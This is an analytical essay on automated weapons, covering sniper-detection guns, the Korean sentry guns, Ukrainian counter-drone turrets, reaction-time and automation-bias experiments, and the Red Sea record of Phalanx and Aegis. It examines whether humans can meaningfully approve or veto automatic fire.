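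A 2011 briefing in the archive of NDIA, a US defence-industry association, describes a more cautious arrangement. The system links a shot detector to CROWS, a vehicle-mounted gun that a soldier operates by remote control. The detector marks the source of the shot on the soldier's screen, and the gun turns toward that spot once the soldier clicks on the mark.

The US Army's Serenity combines cameras with the FireFly detector to watch for attacks on a base. The U.S. Army's *Serenity payload detects hostile fire* (2014) says that it sends the shooter's coordinates to the operations centre and alerts the soldier at a remotely operated gun. Defense One's *Combined sensor system detects, locates enemy fire at bases* (2015) says that Serenity can also point the gun at a location automatically. According to StrategyPage's *Serenity To Silence Snipers* (2015), the system points the gun and the operator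 opens fire. Kemp's *Logos fire detector ordered for US Army* (2024) reports that the Army deployed Serenity in the Middle East and that a $19.4 million contract for more systems, for US forces in Africa, followed in 2024. Repeat orders suggest that the Army finds Serenity useful, though perhaps mainly as a detector.

The most demanding test in this group was of CROSSHAIRS, a DARPA project to protect light vehicles. It used Boomerang to detect bullets and radar to detect larger projectiles. Miles's *New threat detection, countermeasure program introduced* describes a trial at the Redstone test centre in Alabama, where testers fired rifles, machine guns and rocket-propelled grenades from different places, often at once. The vehicle under fire sent the shooter's location to a second vehicle, whose weapon automatically turned towards it. The programme manager, Karen Wood, said the system met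 every objective for that phase, but she was describing her own programme and gave no pointing error or failure rate.

CROSSHAIRS was also meant to include Iron Curtain, an active protection system that shoots straight down from the vehicle's roof at a rocket inches away. Wood emphasised the low risk to people nearby. A gun that fires at the supposed source of an attack, hundreds of metres away, has no such safeguard. Miles does not say who would fire it.

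### The Korean sentry guns

Sentry guns look for intruders, so they do not need to wait for incoming fire. South Korea's SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin developed for the border with North Korea, can reportedly spot a person two miles away by day and shoot from up to 800 m. Sources disagree on whether it can fire without an operator. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, cites several reports that it can, including one for the US Office of Naval Research. He also infers this from a remark by the head of Samsung's design team that a human should make the final decision to shoot. The remark is weak evidence, because a designer could say the same about a gun with no automatic mode. Samsung denied that the gun could fire automatically, and Human Rights Watch (2012) also described it as firing only when a human gives the command.

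There is less doubt that the Super aEgis II could fire automatically. An engineer at its manufacturer, DoDAAM, told BBC Future that the original version did so, and that every customer asked for safeguards because "they were concerned the gun might make a mistake" (article reposted by everthing24, 2016, in *killer robots soldiers that never sleep*). By then the company claimed to have sold more than 30. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* gives the gun's range against people as 3 km. According to StrategyPage (2020), one remote operator normally handles several guns.

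### Guns that shoot at drones

Drones gave armies a new reason to automate aiming. Some small attack drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands, so radio jamming does not stop them. On 9 May 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced that soldiers of the K-2 Brigade had been the first to use a new AI-aimed turret in combat, and that more than ten units now had it (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs*, 2026). The turret detects a drone, tracks it and calculates its path. The operator then "simply confirms the engagement with one button press", according to the ministry's statement, quoted by Unmanned Airspace.

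Reports conflict on whether Sky Sentinel, a larger Ukrainian turret that aims a heavy machine gun at drones, fires without human approval. Its developers claimed that it detects, tracks and fires "all autonomously", according to Kyiv Post. *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (Ayobami, 2026) reports that in October 2026, after Ukraine had installed such turrets around Kyiv, the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat told AFP that they "eliminate the human factor". But BBC News Ukraine journalists who visited one learned that an operator tens of kilometres away presses a button to confirm each engagement. Their account, which appears in Інше ТВ's *Як бойові лазери і приватні ППО закривають небо України від ворога* (2026), is the most detailed and the most recent. The accounts may differ because the developers described what the turret can do, while the company that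 runs the Kyiv turrets described how it uses them. Centrum.cz's *Kyjev rozmístil proti ruským proudovým dronům kulometné věže* (2026) notes that President Zelensky had not specified whether the Kyiv turrets match the ministry's earlier description in every respect.

The turrets seem to hit fast targets. Ihnat said on 5 October that they had shot down jet-powered drones, including the Geran-5, according to Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*. He admits in Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* that he had doubted they could. Their success rate is unclear without the number of drones they fired at and missed. By the end of the month the Defence Ministry credited the turrets in one private air-defence project with more than 60 targets, but Vivdych (2026) noticed in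 *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv* that the ministry had given the same figure two weeks earlier for all private teams combined. Even if the figure is right, it is small beside the 900 jet-powered drones that Zelensky said Russia launched in a single week, although a dozen or so turrets could have faced only a few of those.

American forces are buying and testing similar weapons. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) puts the Ukrainian turret's cost at $150,000 and recommends that the Army adopt cheap automated defences like it, despite its short range and sensitivity to bad weather. The Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a robotic machine gun from Allen Control Systems, for a $6.2 million prototype contract. According to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026), Bullfrog detects, identifies and tracks targets, then prompts an operator to approve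 firing. The Army has also tested its own aiming software for a remotely operated gun that shoots at drones from a moving vehicle, and the U.S. Army's *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability* calls the results of the April tests promising.

None of these accounts gives an independently measured time from detecting a target to aiming the gun. The only response time they report, for CROSSHAIRS, covers Boomerang's detection of a shot but excludes the time needed to turn the weapon.

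| System | Who fires | Response time given | Main source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | No gun fitted | None | Press report |
| REDOWL | No gun fitted | None for aiming | Builders' demonstration and range test |
| Serenity | Operator | None | US Army's own account |
| CROSSHAIRS | Not specified | Under 1 s, detection only | DARPA's programme manager |
| SGR-A1 | Operator, according to Samsung; disputed | None | Manufacturer's statements and press reports |
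| Super aEgis II | Operator, at customers' request | None | Manufacturer's statements |
| Sky Sentinel | Remote operator, in the most detailed account | None | Developers, operating company and ministry |
| Bullfrog | Operator | None | Manufacturer's claims |

### Why people kept the trigger

Armies had good reason to automate aiming before firing. Automatic aiming saves the time a crew would otherwise spend searching for a target, and the soldier can still refuse to fire. A camera that turns with the gun helps the soldier decide by showing who the gun is aimed at. A false alarm also does far less harm if the gun only turns. DoDAAM's customers evidently distinguished between aiming and firing, since they asked the company to restrict the automatic firing feature it had already built.

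Counter-drone guns have mostly kept this arrangement, but the operator's task has changed. An operator in Kyiv usually has to judge whether a fast object during an air-raid alert is a Russian drone, rather than assess a suspected sniper and the people nearby. Ukraine also flies interceptor drones, so the operator could fire on one by mistake, but that would usually destroy only a machine.

The operator may also have very little time. The company that runs the Kyiv turrets gives their effective range as 2 km, falling to 500 m in fog, while Ihnat puts it at about a kilometre or slightly more. Kyiv Post gives under 200 km/h for an ordinary Shahed drone and up to 800 km/h for the fastest targets that Sky Sentinel can engage. For a drone flying straight at the gun, those figures imply the following times within range:

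| Effective range | Drone at 200 km/h | Drone at 800 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 36 s | 9 s |
| 1 km | 18 s | 4.5 s |
| 500 m, in fog | 9 s | 2.3 s |

The ARI brief estimates that a person needs at least three seconds to understand a situation. If that is right, the fastest drone in fog leaves operators too little time. They may have more time if radar alerts them before the drone comes into range, but they may also have less because the bullets take time to reach the drone.

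TechSpot argues that a final button press means little when software has already selected, tracked and recommended the target. That seems too strong for a turret shooting at drones over Kyiv, where the operator may be able to check the recommendation against radar and an air-raid alert. The objection is more serious if the same gun shoots at people. Bullfrog's manufacturer markets it for use against drones, but the company's footage shows it switching to targets on the ground, and TechSpot found no visible software safeguard against targeting people.

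### The case for automatic return fire

Velez-Green argues that removing the approval step has military advantages. Operators struggle to control several guns at once, so simultaneous attacks at different points could overwhelm them. Human sentries also become tired, distracted or frightened. He adds that the split second approval takes could let a sniper escape and shoot again.

The sniper example supports automatic fire less than it appears to, because approval is only part of the delay. If a sniper fires from a window 600 m away, the muzzle blast takes about 1.7 s to reach the microphones, and a bullet fired back at an average of 700 m/s takes another 0.9 s. Even a gun that turned and fired instantly would therefore hit the window about 2.6 s after the sniper's shot, or 5.6 s if approval took three seconds. Automatic fire would help against a sniper who stays at the window for three to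 five seconds, but not against one who ducks at once or stays for ten. A camera that detects the flash would cut most of the 1.7 s from both times.

Snipers seem to adapt to detectors. StrategyPage claims that Iraqi and Taliban snipers learned to move immediately after their first shot because American troops with detectors fired back so quickly. It also claims that detectors saved hundreds of American lives, but it cites no study for either claim. If the claims are roughly right, much of the benefit came while people were still firing the weapons themselves.

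It may be fairer to compare an automatic gun with surprised soldiers than with careful ones. According to the NDIA briefing, infantry who are shot at usually take cover, face the threat and fire in its general direction before they work out where the enemy is. A gun that points within a few degrees of the shooter might send fewer bullets into the wrong houses than a frightened squad. None of the trials described above tested this, but it could be measured fairly easily on a range with dummy bystanders.

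### Bystanders, decoys and provocation

Guns endanger bystanders even when they aim at the right target. Sky Sentinel's machine gun fires 750 to 850 rounds a minute, or about 13 a second, and most rounds that miss will land in or around the city. The BBC journalists had a couple of seconds to run for shelter before the turret was ready to fire. Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser, told Kyiv residents to stay away from windows during alerts, partly because of the turrets, according to ForUA's *У Києві вже працюють автоматичні турелі* (2026). Khrapchynskyi replies that shooting down any drone scatters wreckage and that the turrets fire only into the air. A drone that gets through can also kill people, so firing may be the safer choice.

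Automatic counter-fire against a shooter on the ground would send bullets into streets and buildings. Velez-Green accepts that the sensors of the time could not distinguish soldiers from civilians, and that an operator would probably intervene too late to save the first people hit by mistake. He proposes using such guns only where civilians cannot go. He considers the Korean border zone suitable and notes that Samsung programmed the SGR-A1 to treat anyone there as an enemy, but few places where snipers operate are as empty.

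An opponent who knows that a gun fires back automatically can also choose what it hits. Someone could imitate a gunshot beside an occupied building, or fire a real one from inside and leave. Better detectors can reject some imitations, as Boomerang does with fireworks. They cannot protect uninvolved people still in the building after a real shot, because the detector has located that shot correctly.

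An exchange of fire in Korea shows how hard it can be to judge intent. On 3 May 2020 four rounds from the North hit a South Korean guard post, and nobody was hurt. The South tried to use a remotely controlled machine gun, which failed because of a "system problem", according to StrategyPage. Its soldiers fired back about half an hour after the North's shots, the Iranian broadcaster Press TV (2020) reported. The United Nations Command (2020), which supervises the armistice, found that both sides had violated it. After three weeks its investigators could not determine whether the North had fired deliberately or by accident, UPI (2020) reported. South Korean officials had said they thought it was an accident, but the *2020 Defence White Paper* of South Korea's Ministry of National Defense called it a provocation.

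An automatic gun could have fired back within seconds, before anyone had considered whether the shots were a mistake. Velez-Green argues that sentry guns able to fire without approval would deter attacks by making them more likely to fail. Such guns could not deter accidental fire, though they might deter a deliberate attack.

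## Experiments on human reaction time and trust in machines

A person supervising an automatic gun has to notice an alert, understand it and, if necessary, stop the weapon within the time allowed for a veto. In experiments, people press a button about a fifth of a second after a signal they expect, but they usually take seconds to regain control of a machine they have only been watching. Even with more time, they may decide badly, because many people abandon a correct answer when a machine disagrees with them.

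### Reacting and choosing

Simple reaction time is the shortest time a person needs to respond to a signal when they know what to expect and have only one response to make, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports that Francis Galton measured times below 190 milliseconds in young people in the 19th century. Recent studies give longer times, partly because the computers used for testing add delays.

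Even Galton's reaction time uses almost all of the 0.2 s veto window in the earlier example of a rocket fired from 100 m. A supervisor with a finger already on the button would leave the machine about 10 milliseconds to stop, and would have no time to consider whether to stop it.

Choosing between responses takes longer. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* compares two large groups who had to pick one of four responses. The group with a mean age of 48 averaged 556 milliseconds, and the group of 56-year-olds averaged 728 milliseconds. Age should account for only a small part of that gap. Differences in computer equipment alone can change such results by more than 100 milliseconds, so published reaction times are not reliable to the hundredth of a second.

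Hick's law describes how the time grows with the number of choices. *Information Theory and Cognition* traces it to experiments that the German philosopher Merkel ran in 1885, in which people rested ten fingers on keys and raised the finger that matched a numeral. Hick and later Hyman found that the time rises with the logarithm of the number of choices. In its usual modern form, the law is:

*reaction time = fixed time + a × log₂(number of choices)*

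*Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* explains that the fixed time covers sensing the signal and moving the hand. The extra time for each doubling of the choices is *a*. Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed time is 0.2 s and *a* is 0.15 s. A supervisor then needs 0.35 s with two buttons, "fire" and "hold", 0.5 s with four, and 0.65 s with eight. The fast missile first seen at 15 km leaves a window of 0.4 s, which is just enough for two buttons but too short for four. The number of buttons hardly matters in a 12 s window.

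The extra time varies considerably between tasks. In an eye-movement experiment in *Proximal procrastination of saccades*, choosing between two targets took only about 37 milliseconds longer than looking at one. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites studies in which well-trained people responded equally fast however many choices they had, so a drilled crew might do better than Hick's law predicts. But these experiments use clear signals, each with one correct response that the person already knows. A supervisor looking at an ambiguous radar track must first work out what it is, and Hick's law does not cover that time.

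### Taking back control of a car

Research on automated driving comes closer to the supervisor's position, because the car drives itself until it asks the driver to take over. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) defines takeover time as the time from that request, or from the start of an event that calls for a takeover, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

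Drivers' average takeover times in published studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 s, with an overall average of 2.72 s, according to a review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). The review also cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, with averages from 0.83 to 3.10 s. Drivers take longer when nothing is urgent. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s. Eriksson and Stanton argue that researchers should report the full spread of times because a few drivers are very slow. Similarly, a time window that suits the average weapon supervisor would be too short for many others, and sometimes for that same supervisor.

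The overall average is close to the three seconds that the ARI brief gives as the minimum for understanding a situation. However, takeover time stops when the driver touches the controls, and a driver may brake before understanding what is happening. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* similarly notes that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe. Three seconds therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the time needed to start acting, but an optimistic one for making a sound judgement.

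Driving studies are an uncertain guide to weapons because a weapon's supervisor may have a harder or an easier task than a driver. A driver can often brake safely while working out what is wrong, but stopping a ship's gun may let a missile through. The supervisor may also have to interpret symbols on a screen, while a driver can see the road. On the other hand, many drivers in these studies were busy with another task when they were asked to take over, whereas a gun's supervisor may already be watching the target. A crew warned by radar a minute earlier should respond faster than a driver who was reading.

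### Approval and veto

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a poor design choice, especially when they are still held responsible for the result. Armed forces have a reason to do it anyway, because it lets one operator control more vehicles. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports that in earlier studies one operator could control four or five vehicles when approving their actions, and many more only when the vehicles acted on their own unless someone intervened.

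Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared the two arrangements directly. Their 41 participants each supervised four simulated drones that searched for soldiers along possible convoy routes. Each mission lasted five minutes, and the researchers told participants that the drones were right about 90% of the time. The participants worked in four modes. In the manual mode, they labelled each soldier as friendly, neutral or enemy. In the advice mode, a drone suggested a label. In the approval mode, the drone selected a label and the participant had to confirm or change it. In the veto mode, the drone applied the label and marked the case as solved, but the participant could reopen it.

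| Mode | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | Participants who chose an unsafe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Approval | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

Accuracy was almost the same with approval and veto, and the small difference could easily be chance. The modes differed more in how participants handled the drones' mistakes. In the veto mode, participants left the highest share of wrong labels uncorrected and found fewer of the targets that the drones had missed, as one would expect if people check less when they are not required to open a case. The overall score barely changed because the drones made few mistakes, but a human supervisor is supposed to catch errors such as a wrong label on a friendly soldier. The route choices involved too few errors to support a conclusion.

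The veto mode in this experiment resembled a review, because the drone had already acted, there was no countdown, and participants could correct the label later in the mission. A person supervising a weapon would have limited time to stop it from firing, which might keep them more alert or leave them too rushed to check anything.

Mistakes were also much more frequent than a crew would hope to see, with two wrong labels and two missed targets in each five-minute mission. An air-defence crew might wait months for its first real alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine of consistently high accuracy than with one whose accuracy varied. If that applies to weapons, supervisors may be least likely to catch errors made by the most accurate systems. A five-minute mission also cannot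 measure how attention declines over a long watch.

### Giving up a correct answer

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on automation bias, the first with 135 participants and the second, held online, with 423. The researchers presented the task as drone warfare and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave an opinion, which was random, though participants did not know this. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

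When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. In those rounds their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Participants changed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box. The effect therefore hardly depends on a humanlike appearance, which makes it more relevant to a weapon's control screen.

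Participants had unlimited time to decide, so time pressure cannot explain these results. A supervisor who has the slow missile's full 63 s veto window might defer to the machine just as readily.

Holbrook and colleagues report that participants in the second experiment were less likely to change their first answer if it was correct, which is hard to reconcile with the published percentages. If participants began these rounds with the usual 65% accuracy, those percentages imply that they changed about 70% of their correct answers and 62% of their wrong ones. The first experiment's figures imply the expected pattern, with participants changing 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones.

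It is less clear that the participants were being unreasonable. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, a machine is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree about whether a target is friend or enemy, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the machine is:

*(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%*

The person should then follow the machine. If the machine's answers are random, the same calculation gives 30%, and the person should ignore it. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so deferring to it made sense given what they believed. They overestimated the robot, but they never learned which answers had been correct, and 12 rounds gave them little chance to work out that it was guessing. The experiments are stronger evidence that people assume an unfamiliar machine is competent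 than that people keep trusting a machine they have seen fail.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly correct or incorrect, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In control rounds, they received no advice.

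Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are fairly small, and a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often correct.

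The participants were also poor at the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, or 53%, while guessing would give 50%. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have little reason to stick to their first answer. This weakens Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the general public is a fair substitute for the relatively junior soldiers who would do such work.

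Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. The cadets correctly identified 77% of the practice aircraft, against 52% for the comparison group. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets gave up a correct answer 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. The article also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, which appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct.

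The model adjusts for practice scores, so the cadets' greater skill does not seem to explain the whole difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may help, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. People were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys took place three years apart, during which AI became much more familiar. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the comparison group.

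### Deciding in a hurry

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure more directly by measuring how far 28 pathologists moved their estimates towards an AI's advice. Their average reliance score rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it, a modest increase in a small sample. Pathologists with more clinical experience relied on the AI less.

In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the increase cannot be attributed to time pressure alone.

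Whether people see a machine's advice before or after making their own judgment may matter as much as the time limit. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes earlier experiments in which people in a hurry tended to keep whichever answer came first, the machine's or their own. Holbrook and colleagues asked participants for their own answer before showing the advice, as did Horowitz and Kahn. With a supervised gun the order is usually reversed, since the operator's first information may be that the software has found a target. Experiments that ask for the participant's answer first may therefore understate how often a rushed operator would accept a wrong recommendation.

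*To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, however, describes an experiment in which people under time pressure responded faster when they saw the AI's advice before deciding, and were about as accurate. Asking operators to judge independently first could help them catch mistakes, but it would use part of a veto window that may last only a few seconds.

### Errors without the machine, and too little trust

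People make many mistakes without a machine's help. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave 100 young adults 10 s to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and choose a friendly unit to attack it. The researchers selected two groups with different variants of a gene. Without help, the groups chose correctly 83.9% and 82.5% of the time. With advice from a computer that was correct 80% of the time, they scored 89.9% and 87.6%.

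The computer was less accurate than the people working alone, yet people and computer together did better than either. Participants must have rejected much of the wrong advice. They could click a button to check the distances behind a recommendation, which probably helped. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because everyone did the unaided rounds first. Participants still did worse when the advice was wrong than when it was right, so there was automation bias despite the overall benefit. Whether this is acceptable in a weapon depends on which errors remain, because a computer that prevents ten missed targets but causes one attack on friendly troops could raise the average score and still be unacceptable.

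The opposite of automation bias is undue distrust, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In another part of the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the computer was always correct, but participants still chose wrongly about 6% of the time. Some of these errors may have been misplaced caution, because the researchers had told participants that the computer was not perfectly reliable. Others may have been slips or missed deadlines.

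Kahn and colleagues report a much higher rate of distrust, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of cases and the comparison group in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers say they analyzed only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but their number of cases matches the total for all AI advice in the easier rounds. If about half of that advice was correct, the published counts would mean that participants "rejected" around 90% of the correct advice. Presumably, many of them had already chosen the correct answer and had nothing to change.

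Distrust also depends on what the machine is advising about. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants often questioned a robot's moral understanding, and none described following it blindly. An operator who doubts that software should decide whom to kill might still trust it to identify an aircraft as hostile, and in a fast engagement that identification may determine whether the weapon fires.

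Information about a machine's weaknesses can change how people use it. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people used an automated aid to recognise mines. Those who did not know its false-alarm rate became more willing to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms, while the judgements of those who knew the rate stayed much the same. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes an experiment in which 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope. The machine's advice was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. As the title indicates, useful communication from the machine helped people adjust their trust, but a superficially human manner did not. Telling these students only that the advice was right 50% of the time overall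 would have misled them, because its accuracy depended so heavily on the weather.

### From volunteers to crews

Experiments on volunteers provide good evidence about physical limits. Training may speed up a choice, but no known training lets a person see a signal, understand it and press a button within a few tens of milliseconds.

Error rates are much harder to transfer to crews. Crews know their equipment, work in teams and practise the same decisions repeatedly, which could make them better than the volunteers at spotting a machine's mistakes. But they also receive orders and procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if soldiers have to follow a procedure that places more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, they may act on bad advice without any bias of their own. Researchers also disagree about the effect of expertise. The more experienced pathologists relied less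 on AI, but Parasuraman and colleagues cite research suggesting that expertise does not reduce automation bias.

Fear could change the results in ways no online survey can reproduce. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were less willing to change their answer when they had first identified a target as civilian. The researchers interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. But the participants were in no danger if they held fire. A sailor who wrongly vetoes a shot at an incoming missile may die, so a frightened crew might be much more willing than a calm one to accept a machine's warning.

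## The combat record of automatic defences

Automatic defences have stopped missiles and rockets in combat, but published records rarely show whether their ability to fire faster than a person made a difference. In the Red Sea, US warships seem to have destroyed most threats far enough away for people to decide whether to fire. Speed should matter most for weapons that fire in the last seconds before impact, but the public knows least about how those weapons have performed.

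### How Phalanx and Aegis work

Phalanx has two radars, one to search for approaching objects and one to track both the target and the gun's bullets. The computer measures how far the bullets are passing from the target and corrects the aim during the burst. In automatic mode, Phalanx performs every step of the engagement, including checking afterwards whether the target is still approaching.

The Phalanx gun can fire 75 rounds a second, but it is effective only at short range. If its fire is effective from 1.5 km down to 500 m, a missile flying at 300 m/s crosses that zone in 3.3 s. A second missile arriving from another direction in that time might get through before the gun could turn. Navies therefore use Phalanx as the last layer of defence, behind interceptor missiles with a much longer range.

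On American destroyers and cruisers, those missiles are part of Aegis, a combat system that connects the ship's radar, computers and launchers. In its less automatic modes, Aegis tracks and ranks threats, and the crew decides whether to launch. In its most automatic mode, it fires at any track that matches rules the crew set in advance, such as limits on speed, height and direction, unless someone stops it. A crew can set broad rules on an empty ocean and much narrower ones near an airliner route.

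### Five seconds from the USS Gravely

On 30 January 2024 the Houthis, an Iran-backed group in Yemen, fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. The destroyer USS Gravely shot it down without injuries or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East. CENTCOM did not name the weapon the ship used, but unnamed officials told CNN that it was Phalanx, Military Times (2024) reported. Military Times also reported that a senior defence official had confirmed to Navy Times that the missile came within a nautical mile of the ship.

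*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the speed of such Houthi missiles as around 1,100 km/h. At that speed, a missile one mile away would reach the ship in just over five seconds. It would fly about 900 m in the three seconds that the ARI brief gives as the minimum for a person to work out what is happening. Automatic fire may well have saved the ship, unless someone had already approved the shot.

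Nobody has said publicly whether the gun was in automatic mode. The crew may have tracked the missile for a minute and authorised Phalanx to fire before it came into range. The official also declined to say why the ship had not used its longer-range weapons, or whether they had missed. Phalanx may have served its purpose as the last layer of defence after those weapons missed, or its speed may have made up for the crew detecting the missile late.

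The incident was also unusual because destroyers had previously intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to the CNN report quoted in TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. A missile at the same speed takes about 42 s to cover eight miles, enough time for a person to make a decision. *Danger for Sailors Grows as Houthi Missile Gets Within 1 Mile* (2024) counts more than 40 engagements by US destroyers off Yemen up to that point, and this was the first in which a US ship there was known to have used Phalanx.

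### What the US Navy counted

In January 2025, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the US Navy's surface forces, gave the Navy's first overall figures for what its ships had fired in 15 months of fighting. TWZ reported them in *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired*. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* (2025) adds approximate prices.

| Munition | Number fired | Price of each | Total |
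|---|---|---|---|
| SM-2, the standard long-range air-defence missile | 120 | $2 million | $240 million |
| SM-6, which can also stop ballistic missiles | 80 | $4 million | $320 million |
| Shorter-range Sea Sparrow and SM-3, which intercepts in space | 20 together | $9 million to $28 million for an SM-3 | Depends on the mix |
| Five-inch gun shells | 160 | Not given | Not given |

Phalanx ammunition does not appear in the list, so the count leaves out the most automatic gun on these ships.

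TWZ adds that US ships, aircraft and submarines together engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles. That number includes engagements by fighter pilots, and an engagement is not necessarily a kill. *Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles* mentions "380 separate engagements", but 380 is exactly the combined number of missiles and shells, so it is probably a count of munitions. A photo caption in *Fleet at Risk as Navy Struggles to Refill Missile Stores* (2025) puts the missiles fired in the thousands, which is hard to reconcile with McLane's 220 even though the caption appeared nine months later.

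McLane also said that ships had used "about two rounds per incoming missile", which he compared with the Second World War. We can't tell from this average how often the rounds hit. Ships would average two if every first round missed and every second one hit, or if they always fired a pair and either round would have been enough.

The Navy could probably work out the true rate. Ships now send terabytes of data from each engagement for analysis, which takes about 48 hours, compared with 40 days for the first engagement. McLane said analysts sometimes find a software fault and sometimes find that a crew needs practice in pressing the right buttons. Some of the Navy's success may therefore have come from learning faster between attacks. The need for practice also suggests that crews still had a good deal to do during attacks.

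### Ships that the defences did not save

No Houthi missile or drone is publicly known to have hit a US warship, although the near miss involving Phalanx shows that one could have. The defenders made at least one serious mistake, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US fighter in December 2024.

Merchant ships have fared worse than warships. By July 2025 the Houthis had targeted more than 100 of them, sunk four, seized one and killed at least eight sailors, according to Reuters' *List* (2025). Most merchant ships have no automatic defences, and a warship's close-in gun protects little beyond the warship itself.

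The number of failed attacks is a poor measure of a defence because it includes missiles that would have missed anyway. The United States Institute of Peace's *Houthi Explainer* states that most of the missiles and drones either missed or were intercepted, but does not separate the two. If 100 missiles are fired, 60 miss unaided and the defence stops 30 of the other 40, then 90 attacks fail, but the defence stopped only 75% of the missiles that would have hit.

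Shooting down missiles did not reopen the Red Sea route either. The White House's *President Trump Is Standing Up to Terrorism and Protecting International Commerce* (2025) put traffic at about 10,000 ships a year, down from 25,000. In Baird Maritime's *Red Sea marine traffic up 60 per cent amid Houthi target shift*, the commander of the EU's naval mission said traffic had risen from a low of 20 to 23 ships a day in August 2024 to 36 or 37, still about half the earlier level. He attributed the recovery to fewer attacks and a ceasefire between the United States and the Houthis.

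### Saturation and the price of an interception

A defence that stops almost every threat can still let one through if the attack is large enough. McLane cited a fight in which the USS Spruance and its companions shot down three ballistic missiles, three cruise missiles and seven drones. If a defence has a 95% chance of stopping each threat, independently of the others, it will stop all 13 only about half the time. At 99%, it will do so 88% of the time.

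Automation helps here because a computer can track 13 objects at once, while a person judging them one by one soon falls behind. But each interception still uses up ammunition, however quickly the system decides to fire. The Navy fired more air-defence missiles in those 15 months than in the previous 30 years, according to Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*. Rear Admiral Pyle told Janes, a defence publisher, that the Navy had spent a billion dollars on munitions, though that figure may include weapons fired at targets on land.

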